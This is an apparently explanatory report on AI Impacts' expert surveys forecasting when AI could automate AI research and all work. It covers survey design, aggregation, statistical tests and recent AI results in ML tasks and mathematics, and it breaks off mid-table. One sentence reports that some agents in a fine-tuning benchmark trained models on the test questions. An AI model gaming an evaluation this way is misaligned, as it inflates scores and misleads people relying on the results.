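# What surveyed machine-learning researchers predict about automating the AI researcher's job

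## How the surveys asked about the AI researcher's job

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asks machine-learning researchers when machines will be able to do various kinds of human work. The survey ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with mostly identical questions. Some questions are about single tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model (improving an existing model with further training). Others are about whole occupations, including the respondents' own job of AI researcher.

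The forecasts for tasks and for jobs seem inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 respondents as a group gave AI an even chance of being able to carry out a machine-learning study and write a publishable paper on it within 19 years, or by about 2042. For all human occupations, the even-chance date was 2116. The date for the AI researcher's job falls between the two. How far these dates conflict depends on what the questions asked, who answered them, and how AI Impacts combined thousands of answers into single years.

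### Who answered

AI Impacts recruited its respondents from researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues. In 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conferences in 2021. They were a random half of those conferences' authors, and the other half were assigned to a different survey. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

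The much larger 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and did not repeat the halving. Of 18,459 authors with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a pilot that offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered another group nothing. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone, though in some countries only the donation was available. The median respondent took about 16 minutes, and 95% of respondents finished the survey, compared with 73% the year before.

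A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and implied a rate of around 10% for invitation lists above 20,000 people. The change of venues has little effect on comparisons between the two years. Within the 2023 sample, forecasts from authors at the two original conferences and authors at the four added venues differed by less than half a year for the job of AI researcher, and by about six years for the automation of all jobs.

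### What counts as automation

The survey uses two definitions of machines surpassing human workers, one based on tasks and the other on occupations. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without human help, can do every task to a higher standard than people and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

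In both definitions, the surveys tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both definitions also count a job as automatable once machines could do it, even if no employer ever uses them for it. For HLMI only, the surveys also tell respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

The surveys used a different test for single tasks, which count as feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get a machine to do them in under a year, even if the lab would choose not to. This test is easier to meet than the one for jobs, partly because it sets no limit on cost. A system that writes one acceptable paper would count however much the lab spent on it, while the job of AI researcher counts only when machines do it for less than people cost. A task can also count before anyone has started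 building the system, as long as the work would take less than a year. Some gap between the dates for tasks and the dates for jobs would therefore appear even if respondents' views were consistent.

Each task comes with a description of a sentence or more, which often specifies what the machine starts with and how good the result must be. But the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) names the job only as "AI researcher" and doesn't list its duties. Respondents had to decide whether the job includes choosing the research question, supervising students or winning grants.

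### The order of the questions

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some participants received the HLMI question, about all tasks, and others received the FAOL question, about all jobs, so no respondent had to reconcile the two dates. The allocation was random, so the two groups should differ only by chance. The 2023 forecasts rest on 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The question about AI researchers went to the FAOL group.

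That group worked through a fixed sequence:

1. Four occupations in a grid: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, with three numbers to fill in for each.
2. An existing occupation of the respondent's own choosing, which they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and three numbers for that.
3. The definition of FAOL, and three numbers for all occupations.

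These respondents had already written fifteen numbers when they reached the FAOL question, and had just named a job they thought unusually hard to automate. The HLMI group read one definition and wrote three numbers. Grace and colleagues mention the sequence of questions leading up to FAOL as one possible reason the two forecasts differ so much.

The questions about tasks were a separate part of the survey. In 2023, each respondent saw four of the 39 tasks, so each task received around 250 estimates. Seven of the tasks, including the machine-learning paper, were new that year and have no 2022 forecasts for comparison.

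### Two ways of asking for a date

Every question about timing had two versions, and AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one of them for the whole survey. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years. An earlier survey mistakenly used 40 years instead of 50 for HLMI, and later surveys kept the 40 so that their results could be compared.

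In principle, both versions measure the same thing, three points on a respondent's curve of probability against time, but the answers differed greatly. In 2023, respondents given fixed years placed an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those given fixed probabilities placed it 17 years away. Fixed-years answers were also later in 2016 and 2022.

The difference appears in the raw answers, so the later statistics did not create it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data and tabulated the answers before any processing. The median fixed-probabilities respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median fixed-years respondent gave it a 30% chance. The answers about retail salespeople show the same pattern. The median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do that job by 2043,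 while about 85% of fixed-probabilities respondents dated the 50% chance to that year or earlier.

Grace and colleagues do not know which framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. A published year for HLMI therefore falls between the answers of two groups, which differ by a factor of two because of the wording alone. Comparisons between surveys are more reliable, since each survey used the same two framings.

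### From three numbers to one curve

The analysts first discard impossible answers, in which an event is less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one. They also convert calendar years, such as "2033", that respondents entered instead of a number of years.

The analysts then turn each person's three pairs of year and probability into a continuous curve. They use the gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it starts at zero and can have a long right tail. Its cumulative form, F(t), gives the probability that the event has happened within t years. They choose the curve's two parameters, shape and scale, to minimise the squared gaps between F(t) and the three probabilities. Two parameters are generally too few to match three points exactly, so some curves fit badly. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, where the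 fitted curve gives 99.98%. When he used curves that pass through all three points, the aggregate barely changed.

The last step is to average the curves. For every future year the analysts add up the respondents' probabilities and divide by the number of respondents, n:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The result is the aggregate forecast, and the 50% year is the year in which it reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance that machines can do the job by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%. The average is 50%, so 2050 is the group's 50% year, although only one of the three would have named 2050 as their own.

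If the second person also says 10%, the average drops to about 37% and the 50% year moves later. The median drops much further, to 10%. Adamczewski prefers to aggregate the survey with the median, but says he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Under either method, an aggregate of 50% can occur when respondents agree or when they are split. For FAOL they are largely split, as Adamczewski found that their probabilities for 2080 and for 2100 form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%.

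Some respondents wrote "never" or "infinity". In 2023 the analysts entered these answers as 100,000,000 years, and in 2022 they used the highest number of years any other respondent had given. Such entries would badly distort an average of years. For the 50% question about FAOL, the raw 2023 answers have a median of 70 years but a mean of 784,000, and fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem, because a person who says "never" adds roughly zero to the average for 2050 or 2100 whether the entry is ten thousand years or a hundred million. Grace and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to the exact figure. These answers still lower the average in every year, and if more than half of a group put an event's chance near zero for some year, the aggregate cannot have reached 50% by then.

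### Who stayed away

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts could reach in 2023 did not take part. To check whether they resembled those who did, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment, with industry researchers 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, though they made up about a tenth of each group. Researchers with 1,000 citations or more responded at 69% of the base rate, and researchers in Asia at 84% of it.

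People with strong views on superhuman AI might be especially likely to answer a survey like this. The invitation gave them few clues about the content, since it described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although it did link to earlier surveys. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so it is very unlikely that enthusiasts or campaigners dominated the sample. This also means that most of these forecasts come from people who had not studied the question closely.

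The checks cannot show that the majority who did not respond would have given the same dates. AI Impacts could look up a non-respondent's employer but not their opinions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, says she knows of a few people who declined to take part because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people were something like 10% of non-respondents, but she doubts that figure.

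Most of the traits that the team checked had no statistically significant link with forecasts for HLMI. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the groups compared were small. The comparison by citations, for example, used four groups of 53 to 63 people, which can easily hide a difference of several years. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a sample with its full share of researchers from Asia would probably have produced slightly earlier dates. The shortage of industry researchers is harder to dismiss for forecasts about the AI researcher's job, because people inside companies may know more about how much of their own work machines already do, and the published checks on these traits cover only HLMI.

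Respondents also skipped the fixed-probabilities version of the question about AI researchers more often than any other question. Of those who saw it, 90.3% answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey's main questions. For the year by which those who answered gave automation a 50% chance on average, including everyone who skipped the question would have lowered the average to about 45% if they had all put the chance near zero, or raised it to about 55% if they had all been certain of automation by then.

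## Forecasts for the job of AI researcher and for all work

Between 2016 and 2022, the surveyed researchers hardly changed their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 2016 respondents gave it an even chance by 2061, and the 2022 respondents by 2060. The 2023 respondents, surveyed fourteen months later, gave 2047. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved further, from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023.

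| Survey | HLMI, 10% year | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 10% year | FAOL, 50% year | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 259, 97 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 461, 202 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 1,714, 774 |

The counts for 2016 cover all answers, while the later counts leave out unusable ones.

Two of these dates appear elsewhere with slightly different values. The 2025 journal article by Grace and colleagues gives the 2016 survey's date for FAOL as 2138 in a table but 2136 in the text. The difference probably goes back to the first report on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which gives the wait as 120 years in the abstract and 122 years in the body. AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning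 moved it by a year.

Even if a forecast date stays the same, the wait gets shorter as years pass. The forecast wait for HLMI was 45 years in the 2016 survey, about 37 in the 2022 survey and 24 in the 2023 survey. For FAOL, it was 122, 142 and then 93 years. Between 2022 and 2023, both waits shrank by roughly a third, although the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier.

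For both HLMI and FAOL, the 10% year was slightly later in 2023 than in 2016, while the 50% year was earlier. The aggregate 10% year depends heavily on the minority who expect automation soon, because the average reaches 10% once a tenth of respondents feel sure of an early date. In 2016 the median answer for a 10% chance of FAOL was 50 years, compared with 20 years in the aggregate forecast.

Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability during their time in it, then extending that pace in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. Most respondents said that progress had sped up during their careers, so a straight line probably gives too late a date. But the projections are for separate research areas,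 such as speech recognition, which together may not cover everything people do at work.

### The AI researcher's job

The published results of the 2023 survey show only that the 50% year for the AI researcher's job falls between 2053 and 2116. Grace and colleagues plot the year on a chart but don't print the number. It comes after the 50% years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the surgeon's job, and before the 50% year for full automation of labor (FAOL), which is 2116. The surgeon's 50% year was 2053 in the 2016 survey and later in the 2023 survey, so the AI researcher's must also be after 2053.

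The forecast date for the job becoming fully automatable was about 25 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, according to AI Impacts' summary of the results.

Grace and colleagues broke down the 2016 forecast by where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in Europe gave an even chance that the AI researcher's job would be automated within 80 years, by 2096. The figure was 109 years (2125) for those who studied in Asia and about 124 years (2140) for those who studied in North America. These three groups made up more than 80% of respondents, so the date for the whole sample was probably between 2096 and 2140.

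The regional figures also contain a contradiction. Respondents who had studied in Asia forecast FAOL in 104 years, five years earlier than their forecast for the automation of AI researchers, although FAOL by definition includes AI researchers. The whole 2016 survey had only 97 answers about FAOL, so each regional group had a few dozen people at most, and differences of a few years between such small groups mean little.

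Among the four named occupations, the forecast date for automation moved earlier after 2016 only for AI researchers and moved later for the other three. In 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of automation by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. By 2023 the date for truck drivers was about 2035, judging by its rank between two tasks that were each 12 years away. Respondents therefore saw truck driving as about 12 years from automation in 2023, compared with 11 years in 2016.

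### How large the 2023 shift was

Some of the change between 2022 and 2023 could be chance, because each survey asked only some of its respondents about jobs. Grace and colleagues tested for this using answers from respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing about when each event would reach a 50% chance.

The test compares trimmed means, which are averages taken after dropping a fixed share of answers from each end of the range. Suppose five people answer 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100,000,000 years, where the last figure stands for "never". Their ordinary mean is about 20 million years. Dropping the lowest and highest answers gives a trimmed mean of 30 years, which describes the group much better.

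The table shows by how many years the trimmed mean fell from 2022 to 2023. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two years' respondents had held the same views.

| Event | Fall in years | Confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.4 | .91 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 | 1.0 to 5.9 | .006 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 | .04 |
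| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 | .0066 |
| Job the respondent named as among the last | 31.7 | 4.5 to 59.0 | .03 |
| All jobs (FAOL) | 37.5 | 13.1 to 62.0 | .0052 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 | below .001 |

The fall of 21.8 years for AI researchers is measured differently from the shift in the aggregate 50% year. It averages years from only one of the two framings and leaves out the most extreme answers, whereas the aggregate averages probabilities and keeps those answers. The two measures happen to be close for the AI researcher's job, at about 22 and 25 years, but are further apart for FAOL, at about 38 and 48 years.

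The evidence for a general shift toward earlier dates is stronger than the evidence for a shift in any single row. Grace and colleagues ran 39 of these tests, including 32 on single tasks, and chance alone would produce about two p-values below .05. They found 13, all for events that respondents expected sooner in 2023. A strict correction for running 39 tests would leave only the HLMI result significant. The rows for AI researchers, for the last job and for FAOL also aren't independent evidence, because the same people answered all three questions. If the 2022 group happened to include a few too many sceptics, all three of its dates would be too late.

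The fall for AI researchers is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The interval covers anything from nine years to 35.

The earlier rise in the FAOL date, from 2138 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in the 2022 survey, has weaker support, and the published papers report no test of it. In the 2022–2023 comparison, the margin of error for FAOL was about 25 years in either direction, nearly as large as this 26-year rise. The 2016 sample was also much smaller than the 2023 one, so researchers may not have become more sceptical about FAOL between 2016 and 2022.

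### Changed opinions or changed respondents

The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, so its earlier dates could in principle reflect a different mix of respondents rather than changed opinions. This is unlikely, because forecasts for the AI researcher's job differed by only 0.4 years between authors from the old and the added venues, while the overall forecast had fallen by about 25 years since 2022.

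The two groups differed more on FAOL, by 6.3 years. But 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the original conferences, so adding the newcomers could have moved the full sample's date by only roughly three years, a small part of the 48-year change.

The respondents' backgrounds also changed, but too little to move the overall HLMI forecast much. People who took their first degree in Asia made up about 31% of respondents in 2016 and 39% of those who answered the HLMI question in 2023. Their HLMI forecast differed from everyone else's by 11 years, so even if their share had grown entirely after 2022, the increase would have moved the overall date by only about one year.

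A change of opinion also fits the timing. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 survey followed a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These systems produce text and code, which are a large part of an AI researcher's output but have little to do with driving a truck. If the 2023 sample had just contained more optimists about AI, the predicted wait until truck drivers are automated should have shrunk along with the others. A one-third reduction, like the one for HLMI and FAOL, would have shortened that wait by at least four years, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of that size.

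The shift in HLMI forecasts also doesn't depend on one framing of the question. In 2023, even respondents in the fixed-years framing, who gave the later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years forecast in 2022 by respondents in both framings combined.

AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of some questions between the two surveys. This could have affected the forecasts, since wording alone can double the predicted wait for HLMI. The people who agreed to take part in 2023 may also have differed from the 2022 respondents in ways that comparing venues would not reveal.

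The best way to distinguish a change in opinion from a change in who was sampled is to ask the same people twice. AI Impacts set up such a comparison in 2022 by contacting everyone who had completed the 2016 survey. The figures for the 2022–2023 shift instead compare the full samples from the two years.

### Researchers on their own profession

In both 2016 and 2023, respondents expected their own profession to outlast the other three in the grid. Many also thought of work close to their own when they had to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers using the categories of O*NET, a US database of occupations. The five most common were:

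- "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers
- "Life, Physical, and Social Science", with 77
- "Healthcare Practitioners and Technical", with 56
- "Management", with 49
- "Arts, Design, Entertainment, Sports, and Media", with 39

The top category includes programmers and mathematicians as well as computer scientists, so not all 91 answers refer to AI research. They are also a small minority, since 774 people gave usable answers to the FAOL question that came next. The order of the questions may have raised the number, because respondents had just given dates for the AI researcher's job when they had to think of an occupation.

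Researchers may predict a late date for automating their own job because they know which parts of it are hard to automate. They may also overestimate the difficulty of their own work, or know too little about other jobs to see what makes those difficult. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no comparison group, such as surgeons answering the same questions about surgery and AI research.

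The high skip rate for the question about AI researchers is odd, because respondents should have been well placed to answer it. The three other jobs in the grid had the same format, so the format alone doesn't explain the skip rate. The job was last in the grid, which may have reduced the number of answers. Some respondents may also have found the question harder because they could picture the work in detail and had no definition of the job to go by.

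### Forecasts since 2023

The 2023 survey appears to be the latest for which AI Impacts has published results. The October 2025 journal article reports the 2022 and 2023 data, and an FAQ that AI Impacts posted that month reports no newer survey. As of December 2026, the newest ESPAI forecasts for the AI researcher's job are therefore more than three years old.

Grace and colleagues compare their results with several forecasts from other sources. In 2023 the median date for a first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was 2039, and a group of experienced forecasters called Samotsvety gave 2043. The ESPAI date for HLMI, 2047, was not far from either, but the date for FAOL was later than any other judgment-based forecast in the comparison. By 2025 the Metaculus date was earlier, at 2031. This change suggests that a new ESPAI would give earlier dates for HLMI than the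 2023 survey. It doesn't show what a new survey would find, because the Metaculus question uses a different test from HLMI and the people who answer it are not a sample of machine-learning researchers.

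## Forecasts for single research tasks, and what AI has done since

Five of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey are close to a researcher's work, three in machine learning and two in mathematics. The table shortens Grace and colleagues' descriptions of them.

| Task | What the machine starts with | What counts as success | Even chance by | Asked in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model | A one-sentence description of the task | It downloads an open model and improves the model's score on a benchmark chosen in advance | 2028 | No |
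| Replicate a machine-learning paper | A study from a leading conference | The replication meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | 2035 (12 years) | No |
| Run a study and write the paper | One sentence describing a research question | The study helps answer the question, and the paper is good enough for a leading conference | 2042 (19 years) | No |
| Produce publishable theorems | Not specified | It routinely proves theorems fit for today's top journals, and also comes up with the theorems | 2045 (22 years) | Yes |
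| Solve a long-standing problem | A list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems | It solves one of them | 2050 (27 years) | No |

For the four tasks that were new in 2023, the machine must succeed "without more input from humans", so a person may set the task but not help with it. The description of the theorem task has the word "autonomously" instead. For every task in the survey, the question is whether a top lab could get a machine to do it within a year.

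Respondents thought research unusually hard to automate. They gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance within ten years, and four of the six exceptions are in this table. The other two are wiring a new house (17 years) and working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years). The date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, 2050, is later than the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Both dates could be right, because machines could outdo every living mathematician and still fail at problems no mathematician has solved.

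### Small changes between 2022 and 2023

Between the two surveys, forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of 1.0 year, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The average change was much smaller than the 13-year change for HLMI or the 48-year change for all jobs, but respondents already expected most of these tasks within about a decade, so the dates had little room to move earlier. Because the surveys were more than a year apart, the average expected wait fell by over two years.

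The forecast date for the theorem task had more room to move earlier, but it hardly changed. On Grace and colleagues' chart of more distant events, it shows the smallest drop of any event with forecasts from both years. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 led respondents to expect the automation of human work in general sooner, they did little to change views of research mathematics. As a result, the 2023 date for HLMI, which includes proving theorems, was only two years later than the date for theorems alone.

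### The machine-learning tasks

**Fine-tuning.** AI agents have already met the fine-tuning condition, at least two years before the even-odds date. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small open model, a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours, with no human help. In the best case, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small Gemma models to 89% on a test of software tool use, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version.

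The survey's criterion is easy to meet, since any improvement on a single metric counts. In *PostTrainBench*, the best agent averaged about 23% across all benchmarks, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned. Some agents also trained models on the test questions, which would raise a model's score without improving the model.

Whether AI can replicate a paper depends on what counts as replication. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 conference papers without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers reached 41% after 48 hours.

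Agents do far better when they can use the original code. In CORE-Bench, a test from researchers at Princeton University, agents receive a paper's code and data and must use them to reproduce the published results. In December 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the test's creators, declared it solved after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95% on the hardest level.

The survey's standard falls between these two tests. Participants in the ML Reproducibility Challenge may start from the authors' code, but they have to examine a paper's main claims and write a report that reviewers will accept. The survey doesn't specify whether a machine must do this for most papers or just one. The *PaperBench* result is from spring 2025 and is weak evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026. Those agents can probably replicate at least some papers to the survey's standard, nine years before the forecast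 date, but neither test measures this directly.

**Writing a paper.** AI systems had passed peer review by 2025, with some qualifications. For *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, though the team judged that none was good enough for the main conference. A few months later, the start-up Intology reported that the main conference of ACL, a leading language-processing venue, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People made that paper's figures, formatted its citations and fixed small errors.

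A strict reader could discount the Zochi paper because of that help, although none of it concerned the science. A more serious problem is that peer review is noisy. A system that produces many papers will eventually get one accepted, especially if people choose which ones to submit. To meet the survey's wording, a machine must take a question someone else has set and produce a good paper on it.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to that. They gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had already answered the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and those researchers may be harder to satisfy than conference reviewers because they had done the work themselves. Still,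 the agents evidently got the experiments to run and failed at something else. Of the five tasks, this one has the weakest evidence that AI has already beaten the forecast, which was 2042.

### Long-standing problems in mathematics

The survey names the Millennium Prize problems as examples of long-standing problems. Each of the seven has a prize of one million dollars, and mathematicians had solved only one before 2026.

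In September 2026 OpenAI solved a second, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. The problem is whether a smooth (mathematically well-behaved) flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. The prize version allows an outside force to act on the fluid, but the force must also be smooth, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that blowup can occur under such a force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

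People contributed in at least two ways. They picked the problem, which the survey's wording allows. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the approach came from earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That shouldn't count against the machine either, because human mathematicians build on published work too.

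A possible third contribution is in dispute. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using AI heavily, and had a breakthrough on August 15. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. If someone at OpenAI did point the agents towards a smooth outside force, a strict reading of the survey's condition would exclude the result, because the agents started with more than a list of problems. They would still have found the proof themselves after getting the hint.

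Two months later, on November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

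The proof is correct. The volunteers who maintain Lean's main mathematical library certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checking programs accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

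This proof does not meet the survey's condition, because Alpöge did much more than set the problem. He chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and spent months steering Claude. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the result, unlike other recent AI-powered ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. The main evidence that AI has already done what respondents expected by 2050 is therefore Navier–Stokes.

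### Publishable theorems

The most relevant evidence for the theorem task is a large batch of results that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports 706 significant results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine's count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. Either number is high enough to count as "routinely", and a single prompt leaves little room for human help. OpenAI listed no human authors on the papers. Some of the results may not be good enough for a top journal, but in May the company's models had already settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

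The task also includes "generating the theorems to prove", and there is less evidence that AI has done this part. In the best-known cases, the question came from a person or an existing list. For example, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, but Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician had suggested the problem to him.

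One result from before the November proof went beyond its assignment. Anthropic reports that when a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it failed but made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's relevant zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Nobody had asked for that theorem, although the question behind it was old. AI has therefore met the proving part of the task about two decades before the forecast date, but it is less clear whether it routinely comes up with theorems worth proving.

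### What early successes show about the dates

A 50% chance that something happens by 2050 includes the chance that it happens sooner, so one early success can't refute the forecast. An early success is more surprising if the forecast gave little probability to the first few years.

A rough calculation assumes that the chance of success is the same every year. If an event has an even chance of happening within m years, its chance of happening within t years is then

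P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The formula fits the survey's other answers well. It gives an 11% chance of HLMI by 2027 (m = 24) and a 10% chance of the automation of all jobs by 2037 (m = 93). The respondents' aggregate forecast was 10% in both cases.

By the same formula, the chance of success within three years, by late 2026, was about 34% for fine-tuning, 16% for replication, 10% for the machine-learning paper, 9% for theorems and 7% for a long-standing problem. An event with a 7% chance is unusual but not very surprising. But the five chances add up to about 0.8, so if the forecasts were right, AI should have done about one of the five tasks by now. It has done fine-tuning, very probably a long-standing problem, at least half of the theorem task, and perhaps replication, which suggests the forecast dates were too late.

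The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the tasks are related. If the two mathematical tasks were independent, the chance of both within three years would be 9% of 7%, or less than 1%. If success at one guaranteed success at the other, it could be as high as 7%. The true figure is probably closer to 7%, because the same few companies achieved these results with the same kind of general-purpose model. Several early successes may reflect respondents' failure to foresee one thing, how fast such models would improve at long chains of reasoning.

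Also, none of the five even-odds years has arrived, so the record to December 2026 could show that a date was too late but not that it was too early.

Others also expected a longer wait. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Surveyed researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem by that same year. Experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

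Early success in mathematics is weaker evidence about the machine-learning paper. A computer can check a proof line by line, so thousands of agents can try ideas and discard the failures without asking anyone. No such check exists for whether an experiment answers an interesting question or whether its result means what the paper claims. Williams says the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. The two results from Kirgis and colleagues' agents that the original authors did not accept fit that view but are too few to establish it.

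## Why jobs were placed decades later than tasks

The surveys' dates for tasks and jobs differ by two gaps that need separate explanations. The first is between single research tasks and the whole job of AI researcher. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of producing a publishable machine-learning paper by 2042, but their date for the job falls somewhere between 2053 and 2116. The second is between all tasks (HLMI) and all jobs (FAOL). Their even-chance dates were 75 or 77 years apart in the 2016 survey (depending on which published FAOL date is used), 104 in the 2022 survey and 69 in the 2023 survey.

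### From one task to a whole job

A job takes many abilities, and machines are less likely to have all of them by a given year than to have any one of them. Suppose AI research takes five: choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, interpreting the results and writing the paper. Suppose also that machines have an even chance of acquiring each ability by 2042. If the five are independent, the chance that machines have them all by then is

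0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

For the whole job to reach a 50% chance, each ability would need a chance of about 87%. If the chance of success is the same every year, an ability with a 50% chance within 19 years reaches 87% after about 56 years, in 2079. That date is well inside the range for the AI researcher's job, so respondents could put the job decades after the paper without contradicting themselves.

The calculation can't show how long the gap should be. Five is an arbitrary number, and a real list would be longer. Epoch AI, a research group, has broken AI research and development at a leading company into more than sixty tasks. If sixty tasks were independent, each would need a nearly 99% chance of being automated for the chance of automating all of them to reach 50%. But the tasks are far from independent, because the same general-purpose models write code, prove theorems and draft papers. If AI gained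 all the abilities at the same time, it could do the whole job as soon as it could do any single task.

The survey's stricter test for jobs, which includes a limit on cost, would widen the gap further.

### From all tasks to all jobs

The same reasoning makes the gap between HLMI and FAOL harder to understand. HLMI covers every task, so it already includes whatever abilities an AI researcher needs. Once HLMI exists, the AI researcher's job should be automatable, and so should every other job. For any year t, it should therefore be true that

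P(job automatable by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The 2023 respondents' answers imply the reverse, because they put HLMI before both the AI researcher's job and the automation of all jobs.

Averaging did not create this contradiction. If every respondent's probabilities obeyed the inequality, the averages would obey it too. Random assignment also makes it very unlikely that the sceptics all happened to land in the FAOL group. The gap is already large in the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated:

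| Question | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
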